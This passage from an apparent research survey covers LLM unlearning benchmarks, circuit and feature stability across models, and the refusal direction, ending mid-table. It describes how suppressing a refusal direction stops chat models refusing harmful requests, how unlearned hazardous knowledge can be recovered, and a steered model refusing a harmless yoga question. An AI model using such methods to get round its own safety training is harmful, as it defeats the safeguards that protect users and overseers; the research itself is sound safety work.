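Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use invented authors so that they know exactly where a model learned each fact. They first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For each question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They test whether these ratios are distributed differently in the unlearned model and in a retrained one. The p-value of this test is called the forget quality, and researchers commonly treat a value above 0.05 as success.

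A p-value is an awkward measure of success because it depends on the number of questions. The 1% task has 40 questions and the 10% task has 400, so the same difference between two models is harder to detect in the smaller task. This may partly explain why forgetting two authors looks easier than forgetting twenty.

None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried produced a usable model that passed the test. NPO with a retain term was the first to do so when forgetting 10% of the authors, and it also passed at 50% and 90% after Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight of the retain term. This is good evidence that NPO works on larger forget sets. But Zhang and colleagues ran all their language-model experiments on TOFU with one Llama 2 chat model, and they left tests on more datasets for future work.

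In TOFU, the model learns the facts in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning, whereas knowledge from pretraining may be spread over many documents and tied to other things the model has learned. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to resemble the case of a private person who appears in a single article, so it suits requests to delete personal data better than attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. TOFU also supplies exact forget and retain sets, which a developer would have to assemble in practice.

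WMDP tests knowledge that models acquired in pretraining. Researchers use a collection of relevant papers to make a model unlearn this knowledge, then measure its accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU. The faulty answers that Cooney and colleagues found among the hazardous questions also affect unlearning scores.

MUSE is the broadest of the three. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists its six criteria: whether the model still reproduces the text it should forget, whether it answers questions about that text, whether an outsider can tell the text was in the training data, whether the model's other abilities survive, how well the method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles repeated unlearning requests. *MUSE* (2024) designs each question to be answerable with a few words copied from the text, so the questions don't test what a model could infer by combining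 passages. Each collection of texts also comes with its own model, so if a method works on the news but not on the books, the cause may be the model or the text.

The choice of benchmark matters because so few are in wide use. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that TOFU and WMDP appeared in 31% of them. Several papers used only WMDP, although Li and colleagues had warned that doing so could give a false sense of safety. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning.

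### Small changes to benchmark questions

Thaker and colleagues then changed the benchmark questions slightly. They excluded adversarial prompts, other languages and access to the model's parameters, and used only ordinary questions on each benchmark's subject.

The TOFU test combines two questions in one prompt. The first asks for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, one of the authors to be forgotten). The second asks for the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, one of the authors to be kept). The table covers two unlearning methods. Preference optimization trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. ECO uses a classifier to recognise such questions and distorts them before the model processes them.

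| Model | Abilov (forget) | Ampomah (keep) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without Abilov | Doesn't name him | Correct |
| Preference optimization | Refuses | Refuses |
| ECO | Names him | Correct |

Only the retrained model gets both parts right. The other two treat the whole prompt as belonging to one set, so one loses a fact it should have kept and the other reveals a fact it should have lost. Both methods had done well on the retained questions alone, but over many such pairs they usually refused, and their scores on the retained authors dropped sharply. Gradient ascent started with a lower score, but pairing the questions hardly changed it. A team that used only the standard questions would therefore have chosen a method that performs worse on mixed ones.

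For WMDP, they took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning. The right answer was still among the options, and the original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, almost to the level of guessing. A variant of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse. These results would be expected if the model had learned to scramble its activations whenever certain words appear. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, with words from the forget set acting as triggers that degrade answers to harmless questions.

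An average score can hide large drops in individual subjects even when the questions stay the same. RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and its computer security score from 65% to 45%. Whether these drops count as damage is debatable, because unlearning on WMDP is meant to remove some knowledge of virology, but a developer of a medical assistant would still want to know about them.

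A method can also pass a benchmark without unlearning anything. Every question-answer pair in TOFU contains an author's full name, except one in the 10% forget set. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the output with a refusal whenever a forbidden name appears. The filter classified every question correctly in the 1% and 5% tasks, and 99.7% of the forget set in the 10% task. On WMDP, they found that ECO's classifier relied on a phrase that the testing software adds to each question. The phrase included the word "college" for many of the harmless questions and none of the hazardous ones. Without the phrase, the classifier was right only 37% of the time. Similar shortcuts mislead lie probes.

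### Whether rankings and metrics hold up

An unlearning method that does best on one benchmark should ideally do well on others. Researchers often used to test a new method on a single benchmark because adapting the code to another took so much work. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that runs nine unlearning methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE. However, the paper's ranking covers only TOFU, with a single Llama model of 1 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the methods would rank the same on other benchmarks.

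The comparison by Dorna and colleagues shows how much the ranking of unlearning methods depends on the scoring. They scored eight methods on forgetting, privacy and utility, and combined the scores with the harmonic mean. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one in tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. SimNPO is a version of NPO that omits the comparison to the original model.

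| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When privacy counts, SimNPO ranks first of the eight methods and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, ranks last. Without privacy, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO sixth. The ranking changes because a forgetting score can be too high. The retrained model has never seen the forgotten authors, yet it scores only 0.31, because part of an answer can be guessed from the question. A model that scores 0.97 avoids the right answers much more than a model that never learned them would, which reveals that it once knew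 them.

If privacy were left out of the score, the retrained model would get about 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. (The paper's table repeats 0.58, the score with privacy included.) A scoring rule that ranks the retrained model so low is a poor way to judge the deletion of personal data, because that model is the ideal result. The rule might be acceptable for removing hazardous knowledge, where excessive forgetting matters less as long as the model is otherwise intact.

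The tuning may also have influenced the ranking. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 trials and picked the best settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer would normally have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favours aggressive settings, which then lower a method's place in the final ranking. NPO might have done better with gentler ones.

They also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set and 30 without them, varying the wording and training settings, and measured how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, with an AUROC of 0.95. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, reached only 0.79, because a model can match much of an answer's wording without knowing the fact.

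A good metric should also give stable results. Developers often round a model's parameters to four bits to save memory. This adds no knowledge, so it shouldn't make forgotten facts reappear. Yet the results of several privacy tests changed markedly after rounding, even though most of them had an AUROC above 0.9. The best metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is about 0.7.

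These results are a good reason to distrust ROUGE as the only evidence of forgetting. They give weaker support for using extraction strength as a general standard, because Dorna and colleagues validated the metrics on one benchmark and one small model, as others had done with the unlearning methods.

### Other models, languages and question formats

The strongest evidence that unlearning methods generalise is that some have worked again on a new model or dataset. Li and colleagues introduced RMU only for WMDP, but it came second of eight methods on TOFU, and its overall score hardly changed when Dorna and colleagues excluded privacy from it. This success is qualified, because RMU lost a good deal of utility on TOFU.

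*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its unlearning method, UUE, with RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B, which come from different developers and differ fourfold in size. On both models, accuracy after UUE was lower than after RMU on hazardous biology and computer security questions, and slightly higher on MMLU. Because the models are so different, this advantage is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But both hazardous-knowledge tests use WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and the comparison comes from the paper that proposes UUE. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets up a more demanding comparison of five methods on two models. It adds a score for the most successful of several prompting attacks, and questions close to the boundary of the forbidden subject.

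Many benchmark studies still use one model by design. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tests six methods on Llama 3.1 8B alone and explains that existing benchmarks likewise assign a particular model to each task. This convention makes results from different papers comparable, but even many papers that follow it can provide little evidence about other models.

Unlearning has generalised worst across languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages and found that forgetting was mostly confined to the language used for unlearning. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the model had learned the facts separately in all ten languages and may have stored them more than once. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested whether knowledge learned in one language could be accessed through others, across 174 languages and three model families.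 It also found that the knowledge remained accessible in many other languages after unlearning, and the languages with the worst results were varied.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that forgetting spreads more between languages that share a script or belong to the same family, and that it also depends on how much of each language the model saw in pretraining. A smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B, run only once, showed the same pattern. Before unlearning, a Gemma model that had learned facts in English scored 97 on them in English, 86 in German and 47 in Russian. Testers therefore need to measure each language before unlearning as well as after, because a low Russian score afterwards would mean little if the model had never been able to answer well in Russian.

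Results also depend on the format of the questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests miss some of the damage done by methods such as NPO, because a model can still pick the right letter on MMLU after its written answers have deteriorated. Multiple choice also gives an incomplete picture of methods that teach a model to refuse. The Harry Potter model had the opposite problem, as its unlearning looked successful in free writing but much less so on trivia questions. Neither format is always stricter, so developers have to test both.

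### Hidden and removed knowledge

A model can give a wrong answer because the knowledge is gone from its parameters, or because the knowledge is still there but something stops it from reaching the output. The usual benchmarks score only the answers, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

There is good evidence that current unlearning methods often hide knowledge rather than remove it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They did this without changing any of the model's parameters, so the parameters must still have contained what it needed to answer. They concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

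The evidence from probes is weaker. Lynch and colleagues' probes found the right answers to easy trivia questions in the unlearned Harry Potter model, but the wrong options in those questions were less plausible and less closely related to the books. The probes might have learned to recognise plausible answers, which takes little knowledge of the story. On the harder questions, they did somewhat worse in the unlearned model than in the original, so unlearning may have removed some knowledge. A model that had never been trained on the books would have been a useful control. Dorna and colleagues had such a control for TOFU, but reading answers from a middle layer gave low scores for every model, so the comparison revealed little.

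A fact that a model gives in Spanish but not in English is also hidden, at least if the model learned it only once. If it learned the fact separately in each language, unlearning may have removed one copy and left the others.

It is easier to show that unlearning hid knowledge than to show that the knowledge was removed. Recovering the knowledge once is enough to show that it was hidden, provided the same procedure fails on a model that never had it. Failed attempts can't prove removal, because a better recovery method may exist. A tester can show at most that the unlearned model has behaved like one retrained without the knowledge in every test so far, and for hazardous knowledge from pretraining there is usually no such retrained model to compare it with.

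How much this matters depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit what users do with it and add other safeguards, so hiding the knowledge may be useful even if the model still contains it. Once a company publishes the parameters, anyone can alter the model, so a low WMDP score is poor evidence that the hazardous knowledge is out of reach.

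## Circuits and features across prompts, seeds and model sizes

Circuit analysis aims to explain how a model carries out a task, which a developer doesn't need to know to steer the model, probe it or make it unlearn something. A finding about one network is much more useful if it also holds for others. Researchers have tested whether findings hold by changing the prompts, retraining networks from new seeds and comparing models of different sizes. Broad descriptions of what a network does have mostly carried over, but the particular heads, connections and features often have not.

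### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should finish this one with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, who appears twice. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

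To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on one of these sentences and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. They then ran the original sentence again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the copy. Suppose replacing head A's output lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, while replacing head B's lowers it only to 3.4. Head A then carries information the model needs for this task, and head B carries very little of it. Path patching refines this method by letting the replaced output reach only a chosen destination, such as the final prediction or a particular later head. They started with the heads that affect the prediction directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed into them.

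They ended up with 26 heads of seven types.

| Head type | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first |
| Previous token | Copies "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses that copy to find the first |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
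| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the main name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the probability of "Mary" |

To test the circuit, they kept these heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes whatever varies between the sentences, such as which name appeared, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a ratio researchers call faithfulness.

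A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire logit difference on the task.

### When both names repeat

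According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the names, discards any repeated name and outputs the one that is left. This procedure should fail if both names are repeated. To test this, they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence was about the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The explanation correctly predicted a weakness, but it didn't explain why the model was still usually right.

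*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit itself on 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Indirect object appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
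| Indirect object appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, which repeat both names, the original circuit outperformed the full model because of how the test worked. In the original circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive input only from the second "John", so the test replaced their input from every other word with an average. This prevented them from detecting the repeated "Mary", and the circuit ruled out "John" because it was the only duplicate those heads could detect. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

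Nainani and colleagues then repeated the search for important heads on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, but the circuit needed ten extra connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. The expanded circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads, but the description of what they do must change, because a network that detects two duplicates must still choose between them. The choice seems to depend partly on word order. The model did better when the indirect object came first in the sentence, and an early head attended mostly to whichever name had appeared first.

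These prompts are all similar to the original sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs, and Franco and colleagues, who found that circuits extracted from individual prompts fell into several families. A single circuit may therefore describe the model's behaviour better on some sentences of this type than on others.

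### Scores that depend on the method of removal

The misleading result on repeated names is one example of a wider problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make when removing components, including what to replace them with and whether to remove whole heads or single connections. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. For the indirect-object circuit, some reasonable combinations gave faithfulness above 100% and others gave it below 0%. Even the method that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, which removes connections instead of heads and treats each word position separately, gave a median well above 100%.

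The faithfulness score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Scores for single prompts also varied greatly in the real circuit, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still not match the model on many prompts.

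There isn't always a correct way to remove an activation, so two teams can report different circuits for the same model without either making an error. If researchers replace an activation with zeros, they also remove information that is the same in every prompt, such as each word's position in the sentence. If they replace it with an activation from another prompt, that information remains. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers built to run a known program. In one of them, a connection carried only position information, so it was part of the circuit when they used zeros but not when they used activations from another prompt. Search algorithms that had seemed to make mistakes recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same removal method.

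Makou and colleagues found that even one automatic search method can produce many circuits for the same mechanism. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The sequences used common tokens, rare tokens, tokens from two frequency bands in between, or a control mixture. The researchers ran the search three times for each of these five sets in each of five Pythia models. The 75 resulting circuits differed in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which might suggest that the models process rare tokens differently.

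They then tested each circuit on the other frequency bands. Connections found for only one band also improved results on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the procedure detected the difference. The study covers connections between components, so the models might still treat rare tokens differently at a finer level.

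When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those that the search rejected. Here, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and it hid the differences between the circuits. To show that two circuits are different mechanisms, researchers therefore have to compare their parts and also test each circuit in the other's setting.

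### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Comparing two models is harder because heads with the same number need not have the same function. If the third head in some layer of a network copies names, there is no reason to expect the third head in that layer to do so after retraining. Trott proposes five ways that mechanisms in two models can correspond.

| Axis | Question about the two models | Example for name movers |
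|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the components do the same job? | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name |
| Development | Do they appear at a similar time in training? | The heads appear after about 5 billion tokens in both |
| Position | Are they at a similar depth? | The heads are in the last third of the layers in both |
| Relation | Do they interact with other parts in the same way? | S-inhibition heads direct their attention in both |
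| Configuration | Do they have a similar geometry? | The heads' weights occupy similar regions in both |

Trott thinks function is probably the only one of these that two mechanisms must share to count as the same. The others make the comparison more informative and can increase confidence that the match is real.

Trott tested development and position on heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes 36 model instances. The models read ten English stories at 16 points in their training. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

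$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,\,i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the one before it.

In all four sizes, the highest score in the network rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The average correlation was 0.99 between the curves of same-size models with different seeds, and 0.95 between the curves of models of different sizes. These correlations exaggerate the agreement somewhat, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will be strongly correlated. There were few measurements after step 1,000, so the experiment could have missed modest differences in timing.

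The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and the layers matched poorly between model sizes. Using another measure of attention to the previous token also changed Trott's results for position, but not those for development. The experiment identified heads only by where they attend, so it doesn't establish that they have the same function. Trott chose this simple kind of head because findings that don't generalise even here are unlikely to generalise for complicated circuits.

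Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head instead of one type. They trained 26 designs, with 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each design the size of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper networks and with longer prompts.

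In later layers, the unstable heads tended to affect the output more than the stable heads in the same layers. The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did, which suggests that networks can divide the work between heads differently and still produce a similar combined result. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps parameters small, made the heads considerably more stable. Training settings that have little effect on a model's performance may therefore affect how well a finding about one head carries over to a retrained copy.

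### The same algorithm in different parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after 30 billion. Other heads took over that role, and the model remained good at the task.

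To see whether the algorithm had also changed, they worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training and measured how much each of its steps contributed earlier in training. For each step, they divided the effect of removing the relevant heads by the effect of removing everything that could have influenced the same part of the network. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were stable and generally above 50%. They were also high in the larger models, although the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the others, didn't use duplicate-token heads.

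Comparing Pythia with GPT-2 small is informative because the models come from different developers. Both have name movers and S-inhibition heads. But GPT-2 small's negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, whereas similar heads in Pythia help by making the repeated name less likely. Circuits in the larger Pythia models tended to have more components. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family and tasks that small models can learn, and that harder tasks may be solvable by more than one algorithm.

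Chughtai and colleagues could examine this more precisely because they knew the mathematics of their task. Their networks learned to combine two elements of a group, as in adding hours on a clock or performing one shuffle of five cards after another. They found that the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and score every possible answer. With $\rho(a)$ as the matrix for element $a$, the score of answer $c$ is

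$$\mathrm{score}(c)=\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct combination of $a$ and $b$.

On a 12-hour clock, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/12)$, where $k$ is a frequency that the network learns. Nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A network with $k=1$ and one with $k=5$ both give 2 o'clock the highest possible score, 2. But the first gives 3 o'clock 1.73 and the second gives it −1.73. The two networks use the same algorithm and reach the same answer, although a detailed description of the first one's internal values would be wrong for the second.

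Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven groups with four seeds each, and all of them used the same general method. They then trained 50 networks on shuffles of five objects, changing only the seed. The networks learned different sets of matrices, and some learned more sets than others. Two kinds of matrix were especially common and one never appeared, so the variation wasn't completely arbitrary.

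### Features from retrained autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder can also change when the language model stays the same. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other so as to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by either vector gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both vectors.

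By this standard, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Adding more seeds helped slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one autoencoder. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no close equivalent. A team that looks for a safety-relevant feature in a single autoencoder could therefore miss it because of the seed.

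*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share only to about 8%. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement, but with larger autoencoders and a different language model.

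Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the language model than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often (39% against 11%).

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs mostly lie in the same region of activation space, even when no two of them match. For example, one autoencoder might have features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have them along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Experiments on artificial data showed that features can be unstable for this reason, though it may not explain all the instability in real models.

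Retraining an autoencoder can also expose features that don't reflect anything the model has learned. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 network with random parameters, most of the features that were stable across runs disappeared, but automatic descriptions of features could still score highly. A feature's reappearance in another run is therefore better evidence than a convincing description that the feature reflects something the model has learned.

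Some autoencoder designs are more stable than others, but the more stable ones can reconstruct activations less accurately. At a similar number of active features, an older design had almost no unstable features on GPT-2, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. It also argues that the gains from an earlier remedy came from giving all the autoencoders the same starting parameters. Paulo and Belrose suspected a similar problem in work that matched features between layers, because all the autoencoders in that work had used the same seed. Seed dependence also occurs outside language models. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about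 0.35.

### Where mechanisms recur and where they vary

The evidence that mechanisms recur is strongest for algorithms. The indirect-object algorithm appears in GPT-2 small and in several sizes of Pythia, and Chughtai and colleagues' networks shared a method across seeds and architectures. However, a vague description of an algorithm fits more models than a precise one. Almost any network that completes indirect-object sentences must tell the two names apart and output one of them, so finding that two models do this is little evidence that they share an algorithm. The account of the indirect-object circuit is more informative because it correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors.

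Mechanisms also emerge at similar points in training across the Pythia models, but those models were trained on the same dataset. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the order in which models acquire abilities depends on how often the training data require them. If so, a model trained on different text could develop the same mechanism earlier or later.

The evidence suggests that individual heads, connections and features vary. Some of this variation comes from the tools, since a circuit search may return one of several equivalent sets of connections and an autoencoder may learn one of several ways to divide up the same space. But the tools can't explain why a head in Pythia stopped copying names during training, or why the middle layers of retrained networks had different attention patterns. The number of heads can also vary. Function vectors needed only a few heads in GPT-J but more than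 a hundred in a Mistral model.

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia and even smaller networks on simple tasks. When Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the names. A known algorithm is therefore a reasonable starting hypothesis for a new model and can save a lot of searching. Developers need to recheck a safety tool that monitors a particular head even if they only train the same model further, because another head may now perform the same function.

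## The refusal direction and tools carried between models

Many steering results came from one or two models and became less impressive when other researchers tested more models. The refusal direction is the best-known exception, because the team that found it tested 13 models from the start. Researchers have since transferred the direction, along with simple probes, from one model to another.

### One direction in 13 chat models

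In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a separate safety classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful.

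This is strong evidence that the method generalises, since it worked in every model and could both suppress and induce refusal. However, it was much less effective on the Llama 2 models with their default system prompt than without it, while the Qwen models behaved about the same either way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the original result was in English.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not extend to larger or proprietary models. They also say the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

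### Several directions and several kinds of refusal

"A single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to change how often a model refuses, or that only one direction can do so. The experiments on 13 models support only the first reading. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the second. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found groups of up to five directions, all at right angles to one another, whose positive combinations also controlled refusal. The weakest combinations became less effective as the groups grew.

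The directions were at right angles but not independent, because suppressing one could change how strongly later layers expressed another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and still found several. They acknowledge that optimising all of these directions towards the same target responses may limit how distinct the underlying mechanisms are.

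Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, ranging from hate speech to questions with missing information. In a Gemma 2 model, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For instance, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that stressed it was not human.

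Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control knob. The evidence is limited, because refusal rates at these strengths were so close to 100% that differences between directions would be hard to see. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in a Qwen model, where it left the refusal rate at its starting level of about 50%.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with refusals caused by a prompt that tells the model to decline everything. In both models tested, one direction was enough to control safety refusals, but even five were not enough for the other kind. Suppressing those directions had little effect in a Llama model and made a Qwen model's answers incoherent. The team built one set of directions by contrasting requests and the other by contrasting replies, which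 may explain part of the difference.

A single direction can have many large entries, as (1, 1, 1, 1) does in a four-dimensional space. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the entries of a steering vector in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model declined gradually in size. It mistakenly inferred from this that refusal is distributed across many dimensions instead of lying along one direction.

Part of the original claim still holds. In chat models from several developers, one direction is enough to raise or lower the rate of safety refusals. Other directions can do the same, and none has been shown to govern every kind of refusal. It is also unclear what the direction represents. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a manipulative prompt has stopped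 it from refusing. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could therefore mix harmfulness with refusal.

### Carrying a direction into another model

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction separately for each model. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether a direction computed in one model would work in another. They used 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Each model could supply a tool to any of the other ten, giving 110 ordered pairs of source and target models.

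For each pair, they fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's on the same prompts, without using any labels. They then computed the refusal direction in the first model (the source), mapped it into the second (the target), and added it to the target's activations. They measured success as recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own direction:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0}$$

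Here $E$ is the percentage of harmless prompts that the target refuses, and $E_0$ is that percentage without steering. If a model refuses 2% of them without steering, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried direction, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. The team did not use Mistral as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts without steering. This left 100 pairs.

They also carried two detectors between models. One is a correctness direction, used to choose between possible answers to a question, which they tested on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. The other is a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives recovery for the first three tests and accuracy for the last.

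| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
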